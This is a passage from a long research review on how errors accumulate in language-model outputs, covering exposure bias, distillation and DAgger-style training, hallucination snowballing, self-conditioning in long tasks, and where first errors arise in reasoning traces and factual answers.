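In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found no significant loss as runs grew from 50 to 500 steps. In a third task, closer to language, a small transformer had to close nested brackets in the right order by imitating another transformer, and its shortfall did grow with length. The researchers attribute this to longer bracket strings requiring a more complex expert, and the size of the expert's weights, a rough proxy for complexity, did increase. A long proof or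 coding task probably resembles the bracket task more than the walking task, because later steps depend on details from much earlier ones.

The condition that the learner can represent the expert is also doubtful for language. A model of limited size can't exactly reproduce the distribution of all the text on the internet, and a small model can't exactly copy a large one. Statisticians call this misspecification. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that it can bring back the dependence on length. They compared a model's distribution over whole sequences with the true one using the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the two are identical. If the best available model has a squared distance of 0.0001, next-token training on sequences of 1,000 tokens can pick one with a squared distance of about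 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

In their upper bound, the distance grows by a factor of order T × log W. This holds when every candidate model gives each token at least 1/W of its true probability. Without some such condition, the result can be arbitrarily bad. They also proved that every method that adds up separate losses for each step must lose a factor of order T on some problem. Their example uses separate parameters at every step and a best model that is already exponentially close to the truth, so it shows what can happen but is weak evidence about typical training.

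The data contain enough information to avoid the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a method that compares candidates on whole sequences and loses only a constant factor, but the search it requires is impractical. For a simplified class of language models, they show that no efficient algorithm can come close to that performance if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

On this theory, the less closely a model can reproduce what it imitates, the more its errors accumulate. Exposure bias should therefore be most serious when a small model imitates a much larger one, and much of the recent work on remedies concerns that case.

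### Training on the model's own output

*Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) dates the early remedies to 2015 and 2016. Scheduled sampling, introduced by Samy Bengio and colleagues, replaces some of the real tokens in the training prefix with the model's own predictions. In *Mitigating the Exposure Bias in Sentence-Level Grapheme-to-Phoneme (G2P) Transduction*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2023) used a variant of this idea to train a model that turns written English into phonetic symbols. The model first predicts every symbol from the correct prefix. The program then swaps some of these predictions into the prefix, favoring positions where the model did badly, and trains the model on a second attempt. On passages of four or five sentences, the share of wrong symbols fell from 24.1% to 22.0%, and accumulated error on Arora and colleagues' measure also fell. Choosing the positions at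 random gave most of the improvement.

Scheduled sampling changes the prefix but not the target, which is still the next token of the original text. This weakness doesn't show in phonetic transcription, where that token remains right whatever the model wrote before. In the pen problem, a prefix that now contains 170 would still have "180 − 20 = 160" as its target continuation, so the model would learn to continue as if it hadn't made a mistake. DAgger avoids this by having the expert choose what to do from the altered position.

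Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues proposed sequence-level training, in which the model writes a complete output and reinforcement learning rewards it according to a score for the whole, so the model trains on prefixes it produced itself. But a single score for a long output doesn't show which steps helped or hurt. Removing exposure bias also doesn't guarantee better text. In a 2019 study, He and colleagues tested ScratchGAN, a model trained without teacher forcing, and found that it mostly predicted better after its own prefixes than after real ones, but its text was still worse overall than that of ordinary models.

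On-policy distillation trains a model on its own prefixes and gives it feedback on every token. A small student model writes an answer, and a larger teacher model computes its own probabilities at each position. A common objective is the reverse KL divergence, the average of log(p_student / p_teacher) over text that the student wrote. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that this objective penalizes the student heavily for writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability, but only lightly for never trying other good answers that the teacher would have given.

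The mismatch that these methods address also appears in current agents. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) compared numerical representations of the histories of student agents and the expert they had learned to imitate. The gap shrank slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing steadily. The student ends up in situations that the expert's runs did not cover, although its history isn't necessarily worse, since two competent agents can also diverge.

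Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, tested whether training in those places helps. They trained Qwen3 student models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to fix bugs in real software, using a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. At each turn, a random draw decided whether the student or the teacher acted, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. The student learned to predict the teacher's choice of action at every turn, including those where the student acted.

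On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of such bugs, the results were:

| Student | On-policy distillation | DAgger-style training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 23.4% | 27.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 29.8% |

On-policy distillation was the best alternative to the DAgger-style method, ahead of reinforcement learning and ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs. The comparison with fine-tuning is the most informative because both methods use the same teacher and the same kind of loss, and differ mainly in who produced the situations the student trains on. The reinforcement learning result is harder to interpret because that baseline trained on 293 tasks, while the DAgger-style method had 2,338 available. On 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, the DAgger-style method solved only one more task than on-policy distillation with the smaller student and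 three more with the larger.

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage over on-policy distillation to the early stage of training, when a weak student goes wrong so early in its own attempts that the teacher mostly gives feedback on hopeless ones. The teacher may not help much with those attempts anyway. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that a flawed prefix is unfamiliar to the teacher too, which they call reversed exposure bias. They compared the probabilities that Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b each gave after a small student's text and after the model's own text. The difference widened as the text grew longer, as it did for the student.

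In one method, a student model generates text until a teacher model assigns a step too low a probability, with a looser threshold where the teacher is uncertain. The program then goes back to the step where the probability fell most sharply, and the teacher continues from just before it. It goes back because a bad premise may not cause visible trouble until later. The training text keeps the student's faulty passage and adds a transition and the teacher's correction, so the student trains on its own kind of mistake followed by a repair. This raised reasoning scores by about 3% on average.

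Having the student generate text throughout training is slow, and not everyone thinks it is necessary. *DistillLens* (2026) found that on-policy methods gave better results than training on fixed texts but took longer. Its own method reduced measured exposure bias without using any text generated by the student, and *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) reports another way to do this. Another shortcut replaces the larger teacher with the model itself, which is given the reference solution when it acts as the teacher. According to *CV-OPD* (2026), this can leak the answer into the training signal or encourage the student to rationalise, which harms its later reasoning.

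## Do earlier errors cause later ones?

Errors in a long output often come in groups, but that doesn't show that the first one caused the rest. A hard problem can produce several unrelated mistakes, and a model may become less accurate because its context (the text it has to take into account) has grown. The best way to separate these explanations is to change the earlier steps in the context and measure the effect on what the model writes next.

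### Defending a wrong first answer

In 2023, GPT-4 answered incorrectly that 9677 is not a prime number and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. In a new conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) calls this pattern hallucination snowballing, in which a model gives a wrong answer and then makes further false statements to support it.

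"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested whether earlier errors cause later ones by asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A third asked whether a number was prime, a third whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and a third whether a list of flights connected two cities. Within each group the right answer was always the same, and a wrong answer needed a specific falsehood to support it, such as a factorisation or a flight that didn't exist. ChatGPT answered 60% of the questions wrongly and GPT-4 83%. Both opened with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, although the prime and flight questions take several steps to work out. When shown their false supporting claims in new conversations, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

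These percentages may overstate how well the models could recognize false claims. Every claim in the follow-up test was false, so a model that tended to answer no would have scored well even if it couldn't tell true claims from false ones. The follow-up questions were also narrower than the originals, so the two tests differed in the question as well as the preceding text.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering prevented most of the wrong answers, cutting the error rates to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. But of the 58 mistakes GPT-4 still made, 55 included a claim that it rejected when asked separately. When GPT-4 made an error in its reasoning, it still tended to build on it.

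Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for the same effect in long factual answers by Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, 74% of claims were unsupported when they followed a supported claim, and about 80% were when they followed an unsupported one, a ratio of 1.08. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the shares were 29% and about 50%, a ratio of 1.71. The ratio stayed above 1 among answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. This makes differences in difficulty between topics a less likely explanation, but difficulty can also vary within an answer.

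Chakrabarti also intervened after the first unsupported claim, using a stronger model to adjust the next-token probabilities wherever the two models disagreed sharply. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. The adjustment left the average disagreement between the models unchanged, but it drew on the stronger model's knowledge wherever it was applied. It may therefore have prevented later unsupported claims directly, whether or not the first one would have caused them.

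### Changing the history of a running sum

Sinha and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested the effect of earlier errors more directly. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its value and reported the new running total. For example, if the first two words were "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals were 88 and then 57. The prompt supplied the dictionary and each turn supplied the next word, so the task required no outside knowledge or planning.

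A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an inherited error like the one in step 3 of the pen problem doesn't count as a new mistake.

All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

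Write A(t, e) for accuracy at turn t when a share e of the earlier answers is wrong. The fall in accuracy then splits into two parts:

- A(1) − A(100, 0) is the effect of length, because the history at turn 100 contains no errors.
- A(100, 0) − A(100, e) is the effect of the errors, because both histories are equally long.

Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with an error-free history, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning.

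Larger models were more accurate over long tasks, but they were no less affected by earlier errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Without extended reasoning, all three still became less accurate as the history contained more mistakes. This may be because language models learn to continue whatever pattern their context contains. That ability lets them pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, but after a series of wrong totals, the most likely continuation may be another wrong total.

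This is good evidence that errors in the context can cause new ones, but the task is artificial. Each turn has one right answer, whereas a real agent may have many possible actions and several good plans. The experiment also varied the share of wrong answers across a whole history, so it is better evidence about runs with many errors than about the effect of a single error. Sinha and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, and estimated that it appeared in roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures. They based those estimates on reading the annotations and did not change the histories.

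### Does extended reasoning break the link?

Some models learn through reinforcement learning to write a long stretch of reasoning before each answer. Qwen3 models in this "thinking" mode did not self-condition in the running-sum task. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken the model's tendency to continue a pattern. The program also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may approach each turn more independently. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still self-conditioned when their history contained flawed reasoning, so written reasoning alone did not prevent the effect.

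Thinking models are more vulnerable when the wrong text concerns the problem they are trying to solve. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect draft solutions and told them to check each draft before solving the problem themselves. The drafts came from open models, and the researchers chose problems that those models sometimes solved and sometimes got wrong. On 13 such problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, accuracy changed as follows:

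| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The strongest models lost only a few points here, and on another competition Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing after one wrong draft. The drop for Qwen3-32B is compatible with the running-sum result because a model adding up numbers could ignore its earlier answers, whereas these prompts told it to examine a complete wrong solution. The running-sum result is therefore too narrow to support Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that "thinking fixes self-conditioning".

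Accuracy still fell on most tests when the models were told in the prompt that the draft was wrong. In the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, the new solutions were also more similar in structure to the rejected draft than solutions written without a draft were. The Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy when they judged the draft to be wrong themselves, but GPT-OSS-20B did not.

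Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over after rejecting a draft. On selected problems from AIME 2024, this raised its accuracy after one wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%. The original model scored 51.9% without a draft. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts, so some of the improvement came from relying less on the context in general.

Models may also repeat the specific mistake they have seen. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that when seven open models chose wrong answers on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, more than 75% of those answers matched a mistake already in the conversation. The figure would be about 33% if the conversation contained one of the three wrong options and the models were equally likely to choose each. The models also became more confident after seeing answers in the conversation, even incorrect ones.

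### Removing errors from the record

If wrong text causes further errors, deleting it should help, and it did in the running-sum task. Sinha and colleagues let Gemma3-12B see only its most recent turns, and the fewer it saw, the longer it stayed accurate. The model can do without the full history here, as in the million-step Towers of Hanoi run, because it needs only the latest total, the dictionary and the next word. Asking the models to recheck their totals at every turn worked less well. Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of context because of the checking, while Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.

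An agent can become more likely to repeat a failed action if that action stays in its context. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, just after a tool call had failed. When the models chose among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed call rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% once the call and its error message were in the context. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement showed that the models were mostly copying the call, whose text accounted for 83% of the effect.

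But deleting the call and trying again made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model then had the same context that had produced the call. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deletion did not cause this problem in the running sum because each turn brought a new word.

An agent's errors can also persist outside the text. If an agent saves the wrong venue in a weekly plan, editing the agent's history doesn't correct the plan. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) took 319 runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value and paused each one partway through. They edited the history, left the saved value wrong, and had gpt-5.5 or claude-sonnet-5 continue. They then measured the share of the next two or three unfinished entries that the model got right. These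 entries usually included the wrong one.

Adding a truthful note that identified the error and gave the right value raised the score to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the record to show the agent saving the right value, the score fell from 50% to 44%. If errors did harm only through the text, this cleaner record should have helped. It may have lowered the score by making an unfinished job look done to the model. The two edits also differed in other ways, such as whether the right value appeared in a user's note or in the agent's own action, so the reason remains uncertain.

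A second experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues varied both whether a change to the saved data took effect and whether the message in the record reported success or failure. When the change had not taken effect, reporting success instead of failure lowered the share of tasks completed from 45% to 28%. When it had taken effect, reporting success raised the share from 38% to 49%. The running-sum experiment couldn't reveal the harm from a false record because its record didn't describe anything outside itself.

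Repairing an earlier error may help an agent recover from later errors of the same type. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. They may have learned from the first repair, or they may have been good at handling that type of error from the start.

### Root errors and their descendants

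In the pen problem, correcting 150 to 160 in step 3 would leave the wrong product in step 2, where a later step could reuse it. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), studied such links between errors across whole reasoning traces. A strong language model first marks the errors in a trace. A model then compares each error with the ones before it, starting with the nearest, and scores from 1 to 5 how directly the later error reuses a wrong value or assumption from the earlier one. The first one it finds that scores at least 4 becomes the later error's parent. An error with no parent is a root, and a root and its descendants form a tree. On 500 test pairs, the model's decisions about parents agreed with the median judgement of four experts 94% of the time.

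The researchers then corrected errors partway through a trace and let the model continue. When they corrected a descendant but left its nearest uncorrected ancestor in place, that ancestor led to at least one new error within the next 15 steps in 84% of cases. To test roots, they waited until a small tree had formed, copied the model's state and generated two continuations, one with the root corrected and one with it left uncorrected. The tree with the corrected root had 42% as many errors as the other and was about half as deep.

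The root experiment is a fair comparison, since both continuations have the same history up to the correction. The 84% figure has no comparable baseline, so the two results don't show how much more correcting a root helps than correcting a descendant. The root's importance is also partly a matter of definition, because an error counts as a descendant only if it reuses something wrong from an earlier one. Still, correcting the root reduced later errors even after the model had started to build on it.

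### Is the first solution usually the best?

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then solve the problem again in another way. Jiang and colleagues argue that the first solution is usually the best because errors multiply as the trace gets longer. They compared first and later solutions by five open models on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, leaving out cases where both were right. In 75% to 83% of the remaining cases, both were wrong. When only one was right, their figures imply that the first solution was the right one in 65% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and the test. Later solutions corrected only 1% to 8% of wrong first solutions.

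Models probably make more attempts at harder problems, which could make later solutions look worse than they are. But difficulty alone can't explain why, when only one of two solutions to the same problem was right, it was more often the first. If a model had the same chance of success on each attempt, the second would be the only right one just as often, however hard the problem was. The imbalance could still arise without any decline in quality if models were more likely to try again after a right answer than after a wrong one.

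Difficulty matters more for the averages by position, because the average for fourth solutions includes only problems with at least four solutions. In one such test, Jiang and colleagues took correct solutions by Qwen3-8B, cut them off partway and generated 100 new continuations from each cut. Continuations of first solutions ended in a wrong answer 0.7% of the time, compared with 14.9% for second solutions. If harder problems explained the whole gap, the problems with second solutions would also have a 14.9% error rate on their first solutions. The average for all first solutions could then be 0.7% only if these problems made up less than 5% of the total. Jiang and colleagues describe repeated attempts as frequent, so difficulty probably explains only part of the gap.

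Even a real decline from first to later solutions would not show that earlier errors caused it, because later solutions also have a longer context. Testing whether they did would require replacing a correct first solution with a wrong one of the same length, as in the running-sum experiment, but Jiang and colleagues did not do this.

The later solutions also seem to have had little effect on the final answers. When the researchers stopped models as soon as their answer had settled, without changing anything else, the outputs were much shorter but accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points on each of five tests. Some of these figures are hard to reconcile with the stated method, because a score from three runs on the 30 AIME problems can change only in steps of 1.1 points. If the figures are roughly right, discarding later solutions mainly saves computing time, and the models seldom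 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

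## Where do errors begin in written reasoning and long factual answers?

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, make the clearest case that reasoning goes wrong early. They gave problems from two American mathematics competitions, AMC and AIME, to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They split its reasoning into steps at blank lines, and Gemini 3 Pro judged each step, with human checks on its judgements. A step counted as invalid if it introduced an error that kept the model from reaching the right answer.

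More than 85% of the changes from a valid step to an invalid one occurred in the first 30% of the trace. In 43.5% of the failed traces, exactly one step was marked invalid. The other steps in those traces weren't necessarily sound, because Gemini judged each step given the steps before it and could mark a step valid if its only error came from an earlier one. Failed traces also had many more steps than successful ones. Most of the extra steps came after the error and tended to be plausible on their own but built on a wrong premise.

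### Constant risk and extra length

A constant risk of error at each step can't by itself explain the 85% figure. The earlier example of a constant 5% risk over 100 steps gave a similar figure, 79%, but it leaves almost no run without an error. This model solved 57% of the AMC 2023 problems and 20% of the AIME 2024 problems in the main experiments, and under Zhu and colleagues' definition, a solved problem contains no invalid step. If all traces were equally long, a constant risk that left 57% of them free of errors would put only 36% of first errors in the first 30% of the trace. A constant risk that left 20% free of errors would put 48% there.

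If failed traces run to two and a half times the normal length, a constant risk of error at each step could produce roughly the reported clustering of first errors near the start. Suppose an AIME solution normally takes 40 steps, with a risk of about 4% at each, so that 20% of solutions come out right. If every failed trace then runs on to 100 steps, its first 30% covers 30 of the 40 steps in which the first error could have happened, and 88% of first errors fall there. With the AMC success rate, the figure is 80%.

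It is unclear how much of the extra length the errors caused, because harder problems need longer solutions and also produce more errors. In the main experiments, the model could write at most 10,000 tokens, and it averaged 8,900 on AIME 2024, so many traces probably reached the limit.

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) casts some doubt on the idea that errors lengthen a trace, because the models it tested wrote about as much after a right first step as after a wrong one. It classed a first step as right or wrong by the answer the model gave from that step alone. A wrong first step usually went with a wrong final answer, especially on hard problems. If errors also did not lengthen the traces of Zhu and colleagues' model, more of the early clustering would reflect a real difference in risk. However, the first steps in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* were substantial and often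 close to the final conclusion, so they were not comparable to a single paragraph of a trace.

### Trying again from the last valid step

Zhu and colleagues also had the model continue several times from the last valid step before each error. In just over 20% of the failed traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer. The model could therefore solve those problems from that point, and went wrong because of the continuation it happened to take.

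The share depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 34% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts from the beginning. Showing that the invalid step was decisive would require the before-and-after comparison that Shen and colleagues made for coding agents. The failures that did not recover are also ambiguous. Some problems were probably too hard for such a small model, and in others an earlier, valid step may have committed it to a poor approach.

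### First errors in short mathematical solutions

*ProcessBench*, for which experts marked the earliest wrong step, covers a wider range of problems and models. Zheng and colleagues took problems from four public collections and solutions from twelve models, choosing equal numbers with right and wrong final answers. Annotators could consult a reference solution, because even they hesitated over Olympiad problems. Counting the first step as step 1, the results were:

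| Problem set | Average steps in solutions with an error | Steps where first errors concentrate | Right answers that contain a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 5.3 | 1–4 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 6.8 | 1–4 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 2–6 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 8.6 | 2–6 | 51.8% |

Zheng and colleagues describe these errors as early because the step numbers are low, but the ranges cover a large share of the solution. Four steps make up about three quarters of an average flawed GSM8K solution, and five steps make up more than half of an Olympiad one. Errors come slightly later on harder problems, but the solutions are also longer. Their positions are also less certain. Among the flawed solutions kept in the collection, the first three annotators all chose the same step in 67% of the GSM8K cases but only 48% of the Omni-MATH cases.

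Errors appear at similar steps in other collections of short solutions. In *MPBench* (2025), which includes problems with images, errors are most common at step 4 and become rarer toward steps 2 and 10, the ends of the range. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, errors peak at steps 3 to 5. That may not be early, because the reference outlines for its problems average 4.65 steps, though the models' own solutions can be longer.

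### Longer solutions and stronger models

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to 80 recent Olympiad-level problems, most of them proofs. Experts then marked all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. The models tended to start correctly, and wrong steps were most common in the middle of a solution. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

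The peak in the middle doesn't show that first errors happen there, because the annotators also counted a step as wrong if it followed from an earlier mistake. Suppose each step has a 10% risk of a first error, and every step after an error is also wrong. Then 10% of solutions are wrong at step 1, 41% at step 5 and 65% at step 10. The number of wrong steps at each position rises at first, then falls as fewer solutions reach the later positions, even though the risk of a first error stays the same. The solutions were also finished write-ups by models that reason before they answer, so they omit mistakes that a model made and dropped while reasoning.

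*Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) measured more directly where errors begin, using proofs about robot path planning. The first error came on average 24% of the way through a proof, or 30% when the model was given useful lemmas. If the risk of error were the same at every step, these averages would imply that about 98% of the proofs contained an error without the lemmas and 93% with them, which is plausible for research-level problems. The lemmas may therefore have lowered the risk by a similar amount at every step, with no special effect on the opening.

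In some tasks, errors are clearly least likely in the opening steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) studied state tracking, in which a model must track something that changes at every step. The fitted error rate started at 2% per step and rose with depth.

The choice of which errors to count also matters more in longer traces. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which steps a final answer depended on. In DeepSeek-R1's solutions to AIME problems, almost 90% of the errors played no part in deriving the answer, and the figure was nearly the same with two different annotator models. Two models without extended reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, had far fewer such errors on AIME. A reasoning model tries ideas and abandons them, so a rule that marks the first false claim will often mark a harmless one. Zhu and colleagues' rule ignores harmless errors and marks only those that prevent a right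 answer.

Physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show the same problem in stronger models. Of 237 solutions, 107 contained a false step, and 24 of those still reached the right answer. In 8 of the 24, the model abandoned the faulty idea or repaired the error. Another 7 had errors in side claims, and 7 had calculation slips that did not affect the requested answer. Only 2 had a real flaw in the argument for the answer. In one of these, the model was asked which way a violin's resonance frequency shifts when a mute is placed on the bridge. It correctly answered "down", but only because it had reasoned about amplitude instead of frequency.

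Locating the error was hard here too. When physicists and a pair of debating language models each named a first false step, they chose the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% expected by chance. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) warns that a label can fall after the original error if a checker stops at the first symptom without tracing it to its source.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, marked errors throughout 1,236 long solutions, which averaged 4,418 tokens in 16 sections. The opening sections were mostly analysis of the problem, while checking and reflection became more common later. In mathematics, 16% of the errors were misunderstandings and 15% were miscalculations. Misreadings of the question probably come near the start, whereas arithmetic slips can happen anywhere. Miscalculations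 made up 18% of QwQ-32B-Preview's errors but only 3% of DeepSeek-R1's, so models may also differ in where they go wrong.

### When the wrong answer takes hold

Some studies look for signs of failure without marking a first error. *AbductionBench* (2026) tests reasoning from evidence to the best explanation. Across eight models, traces that ended in a wrong answer contained more unresolved contradictions than correct ones from the first steps, before the model had settled on a hypothesis. The study compared traces within each dataset, but harder questions in the same dataset could still have caused both the contradictions and the wrong answers.

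*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined when Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images, settled on wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. For each wrong answer, the researchers cut the model's reasoning off at the start, at each quarter and at the end, and measured which option the model favored at that point. The wrong option had taken a lasting lead by the midpoint in 33.8% of the errors, and did so only later in the rest. A late lead can still follow an early error. In the pen problem, the wrong product appears at step 2, but $250 cannot become the favored answer until the model has worked through the sales and the rent.

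### Accuracy in long factual answers

Biographies and summaries consist largely of separate claims, and studies of such text mostly find more errors towards the end. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. Their program split each biography into single facts and checked each one against Wikipedia and then Google results. Its ratings matched the majority view of three human annotators 89% of the time.

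The share of supported facts was 94.5% in 100-word biographies and 90.5% in those of about 500 words. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. If a 500-word biography were simply a 100-word one with 400 words added, about 89.5% of the facts in the added text would be supported. But asking for a longer output can also change its beginning. Zhao ran four experiments with two open models on a task whose steps can be checked. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions of the task included.

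Comparing sentences within the same biography avoids this difficulty. In one experiment, 97.1% of the facts in the first sentence had support, compared with 92.0% in the second and 90.8% in everything after the first. Most of the decline therefore came right after the opening sentence, which usually gives a person's occupation and date of birth, rather than steadily over the whole text.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested three possible causes of the decline, starting with propagation. They changed the facts in the opening sentence, for instance by moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had GPT-4o write the rest. Accuracy in the first sentence fell by 14 points, but accuracy in the later sentences was 91.2%, slightly higher than the 90.8% after the original opening. This is a mild test, though, because a model can continue from a wrong birthday and still describe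 Ford's film roles correctly. By contrast, GPT-4 needed a false factorisation to support its claim that 9677 was not prime.

They also measured whether unsupported facts came in groups. The correlation between one fact and the next was about 0.1, and it disappeared at greater distances. They call this weak, but a small correlation can mean a large difference in risk when errors are rare. If 9% of facts are unsupported, a correlation of 0.1 implies a risk of about 18% after an unsupported fact and 8% after a supported one. This is in line with the grouping Chakrabarti found in Qwen3 models. Part of the correlation may come from how the program splits sentences, since one false statement can yield two adjacent unsupported facts.

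The second possible cause was the length of the preceding text. The researchers asked for a section of varying length on a person's early life, followed by 200 words on the person's career, and scored only the career section. Its accuracy was 92.5% after a short first section and 92.3% after one of about 400 words. When the first section covered personal life instead, accuracy rose slightly with length. A few hundred extra words of context therefore made no noticeable difference, but the experiment did not test contexts of many thousands of words.

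The third explanation is that the model runs out of facts it knows well. To test it, the researchers compared 400-word answers about one topic with 400-word answers split equally between two topics. They pooled the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts. For early life and career, accuracy was 86.0% with one topic per answer and 88.3% with two. For early life and personal life, it rose from 82.5% to 85.4%. The answers were equally long, so total length cannot explain the difference.

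Zhao, Liu and colleagues conclude that errors in long factual answers arise mainly because the model runs out of facts. Their evidence supports this for GPT-4o, although they could only infer what the model knew from its answers. Longer answers also contained more filler, such as vague remarks about someone's childhood, which may lack support on the web without being false.

### The end of a long summary

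*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found that summaries became less faithful to the source as they went on, even though the source document supplies the facts and the model should not run out of them in the same way. Four models summarised documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens in up to 30% of the original length. The researchers divided each summary into fifths and used another model to score how well the source supported each claim, from 0 to 1.

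For Wikipedia articles of 8,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.76 in the first fifth, about 0.70 in the next three and 0.61 in the last. At every document length, its last fifth scored 3 to 12 points below the average of the other four. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini declined similarly, and Llama's pattern also appeared in scientific papers and government reports. For Mistral 7B, however, the first fifth was often the weakest, and the last was sometimes better than the average of the rest.

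The nature of summaries alone doesn't explain the decline, even if they naturally end with less important material that is harder to support. Yang and colleagues tested this by comparing Llama's summaries of news articles with ones written by people. The human summaries scored lower in the middle but recovered by the end, whereas Llama's fell below 0.6.

Their other explanation is that a model's attention shifts from the source to its own text as it writes. Llama gave nearly four times as much attention to the last sentence of its summary as to the first or the middle one, while Mistral gave all three about the same amount. This fits the difference between the two models' error patterns, but a comparison of two models can't establish the cause. Summarising the document in pieces and merging the results reduced Llama's drop in the last fifth from 10 points to 2. That is consistent with the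 attention explanation, but summarising in pieces would also help if long outputs caused problems for some other reason.

The scoring method may exaggerate the decline. It compares each claim with one piece of the source at a time and keeps the best match. A closing sentence that correctly combines several parts of a document could score badly because no single part supports all of it.

### Why reasoning and factual lists can differ

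A model writing a biography can begin with the facts it is most likely to get right and leave obscure details for later. In a mathematical problem, it has to interpret the question and choose a method first, even when its confidence in either is low. Later steps depend on those choices, whereas most facts in a biography would still be true if an earlier one were wrong. Errors could therefore be more common at the start of reasoning and at the end of factual text.

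The studies also count different things. Research on reasoning usually records the first error, while research on factual text records the share of all claims that are wrong at each position. First errors can tend to come early even when errors become more common later in the text. For example, the risk of error in a biography with 60 facts might rise steadily from 4% for the first fact to 14% for the last, with each error independent of the others. Errors would then be more than three times as common at the end as at the beginning, yet 64% of biographies with at least one error would have their first one in the opening 30% of the text.

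## How early do agents make the mistake that decides a run?

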